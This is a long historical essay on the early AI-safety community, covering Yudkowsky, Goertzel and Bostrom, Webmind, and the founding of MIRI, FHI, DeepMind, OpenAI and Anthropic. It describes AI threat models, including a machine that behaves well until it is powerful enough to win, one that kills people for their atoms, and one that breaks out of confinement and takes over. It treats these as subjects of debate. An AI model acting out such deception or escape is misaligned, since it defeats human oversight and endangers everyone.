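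Yudkowsky had written a lot about AI but had not built a working one. After *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) reviewed his mistakes, one reader jokingly asked to see the code. Others complained that he moved straight to a machine that was already superhuman without saying how engineers would get there. By then he could reply that writing a self-improving program before solving Friendliness would kill people. This position was consistent, but it meant that no experiment could show which parts of his designs were wrong, so he had to find the errors by thinking harder.

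He also had no qualifications. *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview in Scientific American, noted that he had never attended college and said his essays "exude the arrogance of the autodidact", but also called him stubbornly original. Goertzel and Drexler, who both had doctorates, had praised *Creating Friendly AI*. Goertzel called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. They belonged to the same small circle, so their praise is better evidence that the work was worth reading than that it was right.

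Yudkowsky had no degree, and training in philosophy might have saved him some time. His early theory depended on the assumption that any mind that recognises what is right must be moved to do it. Philosophers call this kind of view moral internalism and have long disagreed about it. Bostrom, a philosophy student, questioned the assumption in 1998, about two years before Yudkowsky began designing for the possibility that it was false.

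The most serious objection was that the plan relied too heavily on one person. In the September 2000 message, Yudkowsky wrote that he was confident he could create a Friendly AI mainly because his own goal system had the same abstract structure as the one he wanted to build. Nobody else could check whether it did. The 2004 proposal partly answered the objection, since humanity would supply the values and the programmers would supply only the method of working them out. But a few programmers would still have to write that method, which would determine whose wishes counted and how far to extrapolate them.

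### From building to banning

Yudkowsky now rejects almost every part of his first view. The economist Bryan Caplan quoted a summary in which Yudkowsky says that intelligence can serve any goal, that AIs are "not automatically nice" and that moral internalism is false. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but found the rest too full of jargon to judge.

| | 1998–1999 | 2001 | 2004 | 2025–2026 |
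|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does intelligence bring good values? | Yes, if any values are right | Not reliably | No | No |
| Who should supply the AI's goals? | The AI itself | Programmers at first, with the AI correcting them | Humanity, through the AI's extrapolation | Nobody knows how to supply them |
| What is the main danger? | War with nanotechnology | A badly designed AI | A self-improving AI that its makers don't understand | Any superintelligence built with present methods |
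| What should people do? | Build a seed AI by 2010 | Build a Friendly AI | Solve Friendliness before anyone builds one | Stop everyone from building one |

He now expects the outcome he called easy in 2004, because developers train language models by keeping what works and only partly understand what goes on inside them. In a February 2023 podcast interview, printed in Bankless' *Full Transcript*, he said that AI at the time could not end the world by itself, but that the money going into the field would probably accomplish something. In 2025 he and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence made this way would have goals its makers did not intend and would kill everyone in pursuing them.

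Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, whose company Mechanize is accused of helping to destroy the world, replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). Their main complaint is that Yudkowsky's theory can't be proved wrong. If he expects a dangerous AI to behave well until it is strong enough to win, then good behaviour today can't count against the theory, and neither can anything else that happens before the catastrophe. That makes the theory hard to test, but it doesn't make it false, and the developers' confidence that training will also work on a superintelligence is equally hard to test in advance.

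His opinion of governments changed last. In 1999 he was ready to evade regulation, and in 2001 he argued against it. In a 2016 interview with Scientific American, he still doubted that any law could delay AI for long, but he now wants a worldwide ban.

### The debate of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Yudkowsky held an online discussion with three old friends from the Extropians list, Max More, the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg and the transhumanist writer Natasha Vita-More. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) recounts the discussion. Its writer, who says he is "not a detached observer" but a committed transhumanist, names the speaker for some arguments and credits others only to "other participants".

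Yudkowsky said that an AI could kill people without hating them if it had another use for their atoms. He now regarded Friendly AI as a failed project, because the field had turned to "black boxes" whose workings nobody could inspect. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. He would call the outcome a success if humanity survived, even if the treaty led to a conventional war.

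More repeated the argument he had made against Joy in 2000, that delay also has victims because everyone alive is ageing, and said that AGI could help. Vita-More said the four of them were good people who had known each other for decades, but "We're not aligned." The writer takes this to mean that people can also live with some disagreement with AI. But Yudkowsky fears a disagreement in which one side kills the other by pursuing an unrelated goal, and none of the four could have done that to the other three. Sandberg and Yudkowsky each thought he might have invented the paperclip example that Bostrom made famous.

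The participants also discussed "Moore's Law of Mad Science", the idea that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Yudkowsky had made the same argument without the numbers in 2004. Others proposed a "technological immune system" as a defense, including vaccines against engineered diseases and AI lawyers to deal with harmful AI. They preferred several imperfect safeguards to his demand for a perfect one. Layered safeguards work well when they fail for different reasons, but a superintelligence might find a way past all of them, so the choice depends on how capable the first dangerous system is.

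Some participants expected language models to be only tools for building something else, perhaps a "white box" whose reasoning people could follow. Yudkowsky planned to build something similar in 1999. A white box would remove his main objection to present methods, but a company with a black box that already works has little commercial reason to wait for one.

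## Ben Goertzel's case for building general AI

Ben Goertzel has argued with Yudkowsky about the dangers of superintelligence since 2000, while continuing to try to build one. He thinks humanity is in serious danger without such machines, and that the safest approach is for many people to build them openly and raise them well. He also did more than anyone else to popularize the term "artificial general intelligence".

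### Feinberg's proposal

Goertzel was about seven when he read Gerald Feinberg's *The Prometheus Project* (1968) in Haddonfield, New Jersey. He told Shapira that he bought it for about a dollar in a used bookshop, but he told Docker in a podcast interview, *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)*, that he found it in the town library. Both times he called Feinberg a Princeton physicist, but Feinberg worked at Columbia, according to the blog post *Gerald Feinberg and The Prometheus Project* (2021).

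As Goertzel recalls the book, Feinberg expected that within a few decades people would have machines more intelligent than themselves, tiny machines that could build almost anything, and a cure for ageing. They would then have to decide whether to use these technologies to expand their consciousness or just to consume more.

Feinberg wanted humanity to make that decision first. According to *The need for long-range goals*, a November 1969 review by the physicist Lewis Branscomb, Feinberg saw this as urgent because technology might soon change people irreversibly, and people who had already changed could no longer judge the matter with detachment. Feinberg therefore proposed a "Prometheus Coordinating Agency" that would involve perhaps hundreds of millions of people in choosing goals for the species, and he hoped an international convention would start the work within two years. Goertzel remembers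 the proposal as a worldwide vote run by the United Nations, but Branscomb, writing with the book at hand, reported that Feinberg did not want to depend on governments.

Branscomb thought agreeing on goals was the easy part. He wrote that every American brought up in the Judeo-Christian tradition would vote to end poverty and that the country could afford to do it, yet poverty remained. He also noticed that Feinberg had a preference of his own. Feinberg believed people could never be content in their present form and called for transforming them into something very different, while Branscomb wanted humanity to keep its options open.

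Goertzel kept Feinberg's hope that everyone would have a say, but gave up on the idea of them deciding in advance. He told Docker that a rational world government could have made safe AGI a priority in 1970, and that the world would then have had it well before now. He sees no prospect of such a government today.

### Webmind

Goertzel took his doctorate in mathematics because he thought the AI research of the 1980s was a dead end. Over four academic books he developed his psynet model, in which a mind is a large population of small programs, or agents, that recognise patterns in one another and create new agents. A prototype he wrote in 1994 used up the computer's memory and did little else. Then he discovered the internet, and thought its millions of linked machines could serve as the neurons of a "global brain".

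In 1997 Goertzel started a company with Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst who had found his writing on the web. Its early name was Intelligenesis, according to a trade-press report by Rogers, and it later became Webmind. Goertzel (2001) told its story in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, a week after it closed. Pazer's family supplied the first money in early 1998, enough for a few months. The founders planned to support themselves by using parts of the unfinished mind to read the news and predict financial markets. A *Wall Street Journal* column brought in wealthy readers, and one venture capitalist recommended the company as "the best cocktail party investment", telling people that if it failed they could at least say they had been in on an interesting swindle.

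At its largest, the company had 130 employees. Sixty of them were in Brazil under Cassio Pennachin, who had offered at 21 to work for a month without pay. Pei Wang, the first paid employee, brought his own half-finished reasoning system. Karin Verspoor was a computational linguist from Microsoft, and Jeff Pressing was a psychology professor who also composed music and traded on the Australian markets. According to *Digital Intuition*, by Goertzel, Wang and colleagues, about 45 people worked on the AI itself.

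Goertzel's team divided the system into modules for reasoning, language, evolutionary learning, and feelings and goals. One process found loose associations between ideas to guide the reasoning. Another made new concepts by random variation and selection, and the reasoning module then assessed them. The team also planned to teach the program like a child, in a simple world of files and directories, but never got that part working. "Baby Webmind" was meant to understand moving house by comparing it with moving a file between directories.

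Version 0.5, finished at the start of 2001, had more than 750,000 lines of code and two serious faults. Its behaviour depended on hundreds of settings that affected each other, and it ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it. The slowness also kept the team from running the experiments that would have found the right settings.

By then Webmind was running out of money. Its market predictor sold badly because investors had seen too many frauds with similar claims, and many customers for its other products disappeared in the dot-com crash. An overseas media company withdrew after eight months of negotiations, and Webmind then lost much of its next funding round because of a scandal involving another investor. The company closed on 2 April 2001. According to its bankruptcy notice, the engine, which would "display true human-level intelligence", had been due in mid-2002.

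Goertzel blamed the company's failure on bad luck, poor marketing and slow progress in turning research into products. He described the engine as three-quarters complete and compared it to a rocket that lacked only its nosecone. Those business problems may explain why the company failed, but not why it had no thinking machine. Nobody had ever finished one, so he had no way to know how close his was to completion. By Moravec's estimate, matching a brain would have taken 100,000 personal computers of 2001, each running about a billion operations per second. Goertzel now puts more weight on the lack of computing power. He told Docker that AI's older ideas mostly lacked scale, and recalled that in the mid-1990s a network of about 35 neurons took three hours to train on a fast workstation.

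### Yudkowsky's visit

Yudkowsky gave a talk at the company's New York office in 2000. Goertzel told Shapira that it was about how "we should stop what we're doing". He put it more mildly in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, his October 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, writing that Yudkowsky wanted to convince the staff "to maybe stop" or, failing that, to think very hard about safety. Goertzel found this contradictory, because on the same visit Yudkowsky showed him Flare, a programming language Yudkowsky was developing to create AGI himself.

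Messages from the time fit the milder version better. In October 2000, Yudkowsky wrote in *Re: friendly AI research* that he hoped to win Goertzel over to designing for a fast takeoff, and that the two were waiting to read more of each other's designs before a fuller discussion. He did not mention stopping. In April 2001, he recalled in *Making HAL Your Pal* that after the visit Goertzel had asked him for a paper on how to build a "Friendly Webmind" with the existing architecture. Goertzel would hardly have asked for that if either man had expected the project to end. Neither message is a record of the talk, so Yudkowsky may still have told the staff to stop. The April message also shows that implementation of Flare had not begun, so Goertzel must have seen a design rather than a working language.

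Their disagreement was mainly about speed. Yudkowsky expected a takeoff too fast for anyone to correct the machine's goals. Goertzel seems to have expected slower growth, which would leave time to watch and teach it. Yudkowsky could ask Webmind to wait while he planned a seed AI without contradicting himself, because he believed he knew how to make one safe and Webmind's developers did not. Webmind's engine was harmless because it was too slow to learn much. But Goertzel was promising that it would soon work, and Yudkowsky was worried about what would happen if it did.

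### A name for the field

After Webmind, Goertzel looked for other people with the same ambition. He told Muehlhauser in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that around 2002 he sensed attitudes were about to change. He admitted that one of his main aims was to attract money and volunteers to his own projects. He began collecting chapters for a book on what he privately called "real AI". That title would have annoyed researchers working on specialised programs, so he asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, a former Webmind employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel thought it lacked "a certain pizazz" but had nothing better.

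TechRadar's *‘Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad’*, a 2024 interview with Goertzel, credits the name to a group that also included the entrepreneur Peter Voss. Voss probably deserves some of the credit. *Re: Artificial General Intelligence Workshops*, a message of 24 December 2001, quotes Voss's invitation to a series of one-day events at which he would present his new company's "AGI model (artificial general intelligence)". Either Goertzel dates the search for a title slightly too late, or Voss was already using the phrase when Legg suggested it. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used it before all three, in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. Goertzel found this out later and met Gubrud at an AGI conference in 2009.

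Goertzel dates the book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, to 2005, although the publisher's copyright date is 2007. Yudkowsky contributed a chapter on how to engineer minds and make them safe. Goertzel recalls people laughing at the new name and saying nobody would pay attention to it if its abbreviation, AGI, also meant "adjusted gross income", a line on American tax forms.

Goertzel and Bruce Klein came up with the idea for the first workshop. Klein's main interest was human immortality, and Goertzel had persuaded him that AGI was a good way to achieve it. Klein tried to raise money for the research, but investors refused, and he decided that the subject needed a higher profile first. They held the workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, charged no admission, and paid for it themselves, with Klein covering most of the cost. Goertzel learned there how many AI researchers had private AGI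 projects that they kept quiet about for fear of damaging their reputations. He told Docker that at ordinary AI conferences, people discussed thinking machines alongside reincarnation and time travel in the bar afterwards.

The first full AGI conference followed in Memphis in 2008, and the series has been annual since. Goertzel kept it open to every approach, so that logicians and neural-network researchers could meet without agreeing on how to build a mind. He believes his efforts had a serious impact, but concedes that nobody can measure it without knowing how the field would have developed otherwise. For anyone who shares Yudkowsky's fears, Goertzel's efforts were a mixed achievement, because they made building AGI respectable before anyone knew how to do it safely.

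### The "Scary Idea"

In 2008 the Singularity Institute and Goertzel's company Novamente provided the first money for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, and Goertzel became the institute's Director of Research. *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, a Lifeboat Foundation biography from that time, describes him as responsible for directing the institute's research division. Goertzel wrote in 2010 that he had never directed any research there apart from OpenCog. The relationship faded after the institute changed leaders, and he gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser.

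That autumn, readers who shared the institute's views filled the comments on his blog with hopes that OpenCog would fail, so that it would not kill everybody. One compared building an AGI without being certain of its safety to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel answered in October 2010 with "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", which IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, reprinted. By the Scary Idea he meant the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He accepted that AGI might do this. He denied that anyone had shown it to be likely, and since he could find no careful argument in print, he put one together from four claims and answered each:

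- A mind drawn at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people. He found this plausible, and in 2025 he added that nobody builds minds by drawing them at random.
- Human values are fragile, so a machine with roughly human values would soon lose them. He thought they were fairly robust, since they have changed throughout history and already take many forms.
- A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level. He thought one was possible, but only after a machine had obviously become as intelligent as a very clever person, and he expected the path to that point to be gradual.
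- A hard takeoff from any design without a proof of safety would almost certainly end badly. He saw no basis for estimating the odds before people had experimented with early systems.

He also doubted that a proof of safety was possible. Such a proof would hold only for an idealised computer and for the physics of the day, and it would need an exact definition of "safe", which nobody had. His own GOLEM design might allow one, but would need far too much computing power to run. He proposed that researchers build artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, study their behaviour, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then choose to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people.

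Critics replied that Goertzel had misunderstood the point about fragile values. They worried less that good values would decay than that programmers would underestimate how complicated values are and get them wrong from the start. Others pointed out that if he expected his AI to have the right goals before any takeoff, he was trying to build a Friendly AI himself, and disagreed with the institute only about how precise those goals had to be. That is a fair description of the dispute, and experiments might help to answer how precise the goals must be.

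Goertzel was right that a possible disaster is not the same as a likely one, but his alternative relied on humanity being able to pause if the early systems looked dangerous, even though he wrote in the same post that humanity would never voluntarily halt technological progress. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) begins with a list of what the two men agreed on, including that humanity was already on a risky course. They disagreed about whether AGI would make it riskier.

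### His position in 2026

Goertzel argues that humanity is in danger even without AGI. He told Shapira that nuclear war, engineered diseases and advanced nanotechnology could all destroy humanity, and that he did not trust the leaders who control the weapons. He thinks AGI could help people survive these dangers and could also cure diseases. In 2010 he wrote that anyone who avoided building it because of speculative fears was "killing my grandma". But he is comparing the risk of building AGI with the risk of not building it, and he refuses to estimate either. When Shapira asked for his probability of doom, he offered "π percent" because pi is a nice number. Without even rough estimates, he can't show that building AGI would lower the total risk.

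Goertzel most fears the period between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when rival governments might each rush to upgrade their own machine. He therefore wants many groups to develop AGI on a network that nobody owns, which his company SingularityNET is building. In his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, he argued that a system that thousands or millions of people help shape is less likely to have a narrow and destructive goal, and that open-source software is often safer than closed software for similar reasons. But in 2010 he said he was much more worried about "nasty humans taking early-stage AGIs" than about hard takeoffs, and open development gives those people the code. Programmers can repair faults in open software after someone finds them, but a repair would come too late for people already killed in an attack.

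After that, Goertzel expects linked superintelligences to form a "mindplex", something between a society and a single mind. He thinks they would cooperate, because agents that share ideas can solve more problems than agents that fight. This reasoning may not extend to cooperation with people, who would have little to offer them.

His case therefore depends heavily on its third part, that AGI can learn good values through upbringing and practice. He thinks its makers should put compassion among its highest goals, design it to understand itself and others, and work with it on useful projects as it matures. He compares this to raising his own children, though he grants that children are born with a capacity for compassion, which engineers would have to build into a machine. His team is already experimenting with OmegaClaw, a program that can rewrite its own code. It sometimes disabled itself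 or badly misread what its user wanted, so the team now has it try out changes on a copy first. Goertzel recommended this kind of learning by experiment in 2010, and it works well as long as the mistakes are harmless.

Goertzel expects human-level AGI in about 2029, or perhaps as early as 2027 or as late as 2032. His earlier dates were too optimistic. Webmind's engine was due in 2002, and around 2007 he gave talks titled "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". He says that the world did not try, which is a fair defence of the forecast in the talks but not of the Webmind date. He doubts that language models alone can become AGI, because they stop learning when their training ends and because he thinks they lack creativity. The second reason looks weaker now that AI systems have produced original mathematics.

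Once AGI exists, Goertzel expects it to become far more capable within six to twelve months. Rewriting its own software could make it ten or a hundred times as efficient, and better chips could bring a similar gain after another year or two. In 2010 he expected researchers to learn what makes an AGI safe over "the next years & decades". He now thinks the most dangerous stage may last only months, which leaves little time for the AGI's upbringing or for a collective decision. He would still double the speed of everyone's research if he could, because he thinks his own group would then build AGI first. But doubling everyone's speed would halve the time available for experiments like OmegaClaw without changing who finishes first.

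Goertzel calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence and goals are independent, "a very dishonest and misleading idea". He concedes that its weakest form, that a mind with enormous intelligence and terrible goals is possible, is probably true, but he says the important question is which combinations people are likely to build. He believes that in practice greater intelligence tends to come with wider sympathy. In 2025 he argued that mammals are more compassionate than reptiles, and that humans care about more kinds of creature than other mammals do. This is weak evidence, because mammals raise their young and many live in groups, which may explain their warmth better than intelligence does, and octopuses are clever but mostly solitary. He also pointed out that training can influence the values of language models. That supports his belief that upbringing matters, but it counts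 against a close tie between intelligence and values, since different training could give an equally capable model worse values.

Goertzel's mathematical work has left him with further doubts. He believes he has shown that a superintelligence with the right design that starts out compassionate would probably stay that way, because it could simulate the effects of changing its code before doing so. He could not prove the same for a machine only just at human level, which could not model itself and the world nearly as well. He also has not convinced himself that an AI with cruel values would become kind as it grew more intelligent.

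By Goertzel's own account, almost everything depends on the values of the first AGI. He told TechRadar that he could imagine an AI as indifferent to people as a house-builder is to ants, but saw no reason to expect this from machines that people build to help them. Yet he also says that the large AI companies are not designing their systems for compassion, and that most of the money goes toward profit and national security. If one of those companies builds AGI first, he has little reason left for optimism. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky largely because he expects to build it before they do.

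## How the circle grew into a field with institutes, money and political attention

In March 1995 about 860 people belonged to the Extropy Institute or followed its mailing list, and nobody studied the dangers of superintelligence for a living. Thirty years later about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety. Members of the old circle had brought the subject into a university, persuaded a few rich people to fund it, and written blogs that reached far more readers than the mailing lists had. Some of them also influenced the founders of the companies that now build the most capable AI.

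### Bostrom's route through the university

In 1998, the year he sent his definition of superintelligence to the Extropians, Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association with the British philosopher David Pearce. They wanted transhumanism to be more academic and less tied to libertarian politics. The association started a journal, which published Bostrom's paper "Existential Risks" in 2002. He defined an existential risk as one that could destroy intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. His list included a badly programmed superintelligence as well as nuclear war, engineered diseases and misused nanotechnology, and he thought it would be misguided to put the total risk below 25%.

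The new category made the warning easier to accept. Someone who found superintelligence far-fetched could still agree that people should study the ways humanity might end, and the category included AI.

In 2003 Bostrom reached a more mainstream audience when *Futures*, an established journal of futures research, published a paper he had written in 1999, along with five commentaries. In his reply, *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, he again argued that there was a substantial probability of machines outsmarting people within 50 years, that the effects would be immense, and that the possibility therefore deserved serious attention.

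Ellen Jenkins agreed with Bostrom about the attention but objected that he measured intelligence in calculations per second. He answered that his estimate for the brain showed only what hardware a mind would need. Jerry Ravetz thought that anyone who knew how often computer systems malfunction would give up "fantasies" about machines getting ever smarter. Bostrom replied that a program modelled on the brain could tolerate errors, just as the brain tolerates its own unreliable parts. Ravetz's objection resembles Vinge's worry about software, and the success of trained neural networks has since favoured Bostrom's answer.

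Steve Fuller accepted the forecast but doubted its importance. He thought history depends on knowledge that large numbers of reasonably well-off people can use, so he wanted reasons to believe ordinary middle-class people would have superhuman computers. Bostrom answered that AI programs would be cheap to copy, and that even a few could have large effects, for example by designing self-copying molecular machines. Fuller's condition has looked easier to meet since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. AI companies now sell their systems to anyone with a phone, though they keep their strongest models to themselves, at least for a time.

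Rakesh Kapoor called AI "value-less and soul-less" and asked whether it would help the 1.2 billion people living on less than a dollar a day. Bostrom thought a technology that helped even slightly with such a problem would be valuable. He left open whether intelligent machines would raise or lower the total risk to humanity, and doubted that slowing their development would help even if they raised it. Graham Molitor accepted nearly everything in Bostrom's paper. None of the objections Bostrom answered concerned how to control intelligent machines, a question he and Yudkowsky had already argued about in 1998.

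By then Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford. The philosopher Julian Savulescu told him that James Martin, an entrepreneur, planned to pay for research on the future. According to legend at the institute Bostrom later led, the university seated Bostrom and Martin together at dinner, and Bostrom won Martin over by talking about existential risk. But Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter on the institute, reports that Bostrom remembers no single turning point. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, its largest gift until then, and part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute for three years. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, puts the institute's share at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, less than 2% of the gift.

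Anders Sandberg, a fellow Swede and Extropian, was one of the first three researchers Bostrom hired. They could not yet work on whatever they liked, because an EU grant paid for research on the ethics of human enhancement, the institute's main subject in its first years. Between November 2005 and July 2007, the institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. Sandberg admits that some of this work served the grants more than the mission. When the institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks in 2008, AI was one topic among several. Yudkowsky, who had never attended college, spoke there and wrote a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited for Oxford University Press.

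### Donors, summits and blogs

The Singularity Institute had no university behind it and depended on individual donors. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, offered in 2006 to match $100,000 in donations, and his foundation had given more than $1 million by 2013. *Timeline of AI safety* lists him and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, as the key funders of the field's early years. It also dates the institute's official shift away from trying to build a superintelligence, which Burden et al. could not date. Until 2006 the institute told the US tax authorities that its purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and it changed that wording in 2007, the year after Thiel's offer.

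Thiel also helped to pay for the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University in May 2006. More than a thousand people came, which was more than the Extropians' whole following in 1995. Kurzweil was the main attraction. Bostrom, Drexler, Hofstadter, More and Yudkowsky also spoke, as did the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who opposed the whole enterprise. The Singularity Institute held a summit every year until 2012. People at the institute noticed that hiring Goertzel, who had a doctorate, and supporting a software project had done little for their credibility, but that their association with famous people such as Thiel and Kurzweil seemed to help.

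Tallinn read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009 and arranged to meet him. Three years later he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and Martin Rees, the astronomer who had once placed Vinge and Kurzweil on the visionary fringe. In 2021, after the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum rose, Tallinn gave away between $15 million and $20 million, much of it for AI safety. Thiel seems to have made his last donation to the field in 2015. By 2025 he was giving lectures about the Antichrist, whom he imagined as someone who wants to stop science, and he mentioned Yudkowsky as an example.

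Blogs brought in people who had never heard of the Extropians. In November 2006 Hanson and the Future of Humanity Institute started *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog about errors in human reasoning. Yudkowsky wrote for it almost daily for more than two years, and in 2009 his essays became the foundation of LessWrong, a site where readers could also publish. He had estimated in 1999 that it took a thousand readers to produce one useful recruit, and the blogs gave him the readers he needed. LessWrong's first user survey, in 2009, drew 166 replies, and the next, in 2011, drew 1,090.

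SL4 had been for people who already took superintelligence for granted. The blogs started with probability and everyday mistakes in thinking, and some readers went on from there to AI. This approach attracted mathematicians and programmers who would never have joined a list about the Singularity. Yudkowsky also taught many of them how to judge arguments before he asked them to judge his own.

A second movement grew alongside LessWrong and eventually had far more money. In 2009 Toby Ord, an early recruit to Bostrom's institute, founded a charity with the philosopher William MacAskill. Its members promised a tenth of their income to the most effective causes they could find, which at first meant fighting disease in poor countries. The movement became known as effective altruism, and as it took up the long-term future, some of its donors turned to existential risk. The most important were the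 Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, whose foundation, Open Philanthropy, made AI safety a priority in 2016.

### Shane Legg and DeepMind

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, went back to university after Webmind closed. In his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, he proposed a mathematical definition of intelligence and ended by discussing the dangers of highly intelligent machines. He then met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had been a chess prodigy and a games designer. In 2010 they and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London to build general AI.

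Few investors would listen to such a plan. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the Singularity Summit that year, where they hoped to meet Thiel. His fund later invested about £1.4 million, and Tallinn also invested. In January 2011 Hassabis presented the new company at the Future of Humanity Institute's first conference on AI.

Legg, a veteran of the early circle, was as worried about AI as many of the people who only wrote about it. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he called it his number one risk for the century, with an engineered disease close behind, and gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. He was nevertheless trying to build it at DeepMind. Google began funding that work when it bought the company in January 2014, reportedly for £400 million, after the founders had insisted on an ethics board.

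### What *Superintelligence* changed

In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk. The chapter on AI kept growing until AI became the book's main subject, and he circulated an early manuscript at the 2011 conference. Oxford University Press published the book as *Superintelligence* in 2014, and it became a bestseller.

Readers of the old mailing lists would have recognised most of the arguments in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The book covers I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, the independence of intelligence and goals, and the difficulty of confining a machine more intelligent than the people guarding it. It also describes a machine that behaves well until it is powerful enough that it no longer has to. Bostrom sorted these ideas into categories, considered objections to them, and wrote about them with much less excitement. People who wanted to raise the subject at work could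 now cite a book by an Oxford professor, published by a university press.

Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book. In January 2015 Musk promised $10 million for research through the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit that Tallinn had helped to found. Bostrom's colleagues won $1.8 million of the institute's first grants. That October Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee. The Future of Humanity Institute had received a little over £4 million by 2016 from private donors, an insurance company and the Martin School, and in 2018 Open Philanthropy alone gave it £13.3 million.

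The book also led many people to picture the danger as a single AI that breaks out and takes over. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, told Ough that the machine that turns the world into paperclips is an outdated kind of forecast, because AI now seems to be developing as many systems. He thought it a little harsh to call this a mistake, since hardly any meaningful AI existed when Bostrom formed his ideas. A world with many AI systems would not necessarily be safe, but it would need different safeguards from those suited to a single machine.

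### How the fear helped to start OpenAI

In February 2015 Sam Altman, who ran Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups, wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and called *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen" on the subject. In May he emailed Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Vinge had used the same reasoning in 1993 to argue that a country that banned AI would only let another develop it first.

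Musk feared that Google would control superintelligence through DeepMind. In December 2015 he, Altman and a group of researchers announced OpenAI, a non-profit that was to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Thiel was among the people who pledged money. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, eight times what it gave Yudkowsky's institute that year. In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, with safety as their main stated purpose. Tallinn led its first round of investment.

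Fear of superintelligence thus helped create two of the leading AI companies and finance a third. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, because he had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing an opponent, and it is hard to believe that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else, since he built none of the systems. The specific claims about OpenAI and DeepMind are more credible, because Altman was there for the decision to start OpenAI and the history of DeepMind's funding supports what he wrote about it.

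Safety research also helped the companies make better products. Ough notes that Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, after periods at the Future of Humanity Institute, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. It was a way of getting machines to do what people want, and it also turned language models, which had mostly continued whatever text they received, into assistants that millions of people would use.

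### Why the institutes changed their vocabulary

By the time Bostrom's book came out, the institutes were dropping the terms that had brought the group together. The Extropy Institute closed in 2006, after its board declared the mission essentially complete. The World Transhumanist Association adopted the name Humanity+ in 2008. In December 2012 the Singularity Institute sold its summit to Singularity University, a company Kurzweil had co-founded to teach people about new technology. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name because people kept confusing the two organisations. It announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in January 2013. The delay probably explains why Burden et al. date the change to 2012 and *Timeline of AI safety* dates it to 2013.

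Having a buyer for the word "Singularity" was not the only reason to drop it. Because of Kurzweil's books, the public associated it with the year 2045 and a merger with machines, which did not help people who studied the danger. Bostrom explained in *Superintelligence* that he avoided the word because it had acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations".

"Transhumanism" had a different disadvantage, because a researcher who wanted computer scientists to worry about AI would also have to defend cryonics and uploading. The warning depends on neither, since a powerful machine with the wrong goals is dangerous whether or not people ought to redesign their bodies. Bostrom was still defending transhumanism in 2003, when Kapoor brought up his part in the movement, and described it as an effort to steer technology towards broad human benefit. The plainer vocabulary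 made it easier for outsiders to join, though it also obscured where the ideas had come from.

### The end of the Future of Humanity Institute

Shortly before the pandemic, Bostrom's institute had about 40 staff. Its researchers had started to publish at AI conferences, partly because AI practitioners doubted that there was any real science in AI safety. In 2017 Allan Dafoe set up a programme on AI governance, reasoning that a technical solution would be little use if companies and governments didn't adopt it. The programme became the institute's largest team.

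In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, stopped it from hiring and raising funds. Sandberg blames bureaucracy. One administrator counted 308 emails about getting one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had approved it. Much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. Dafoe's team left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

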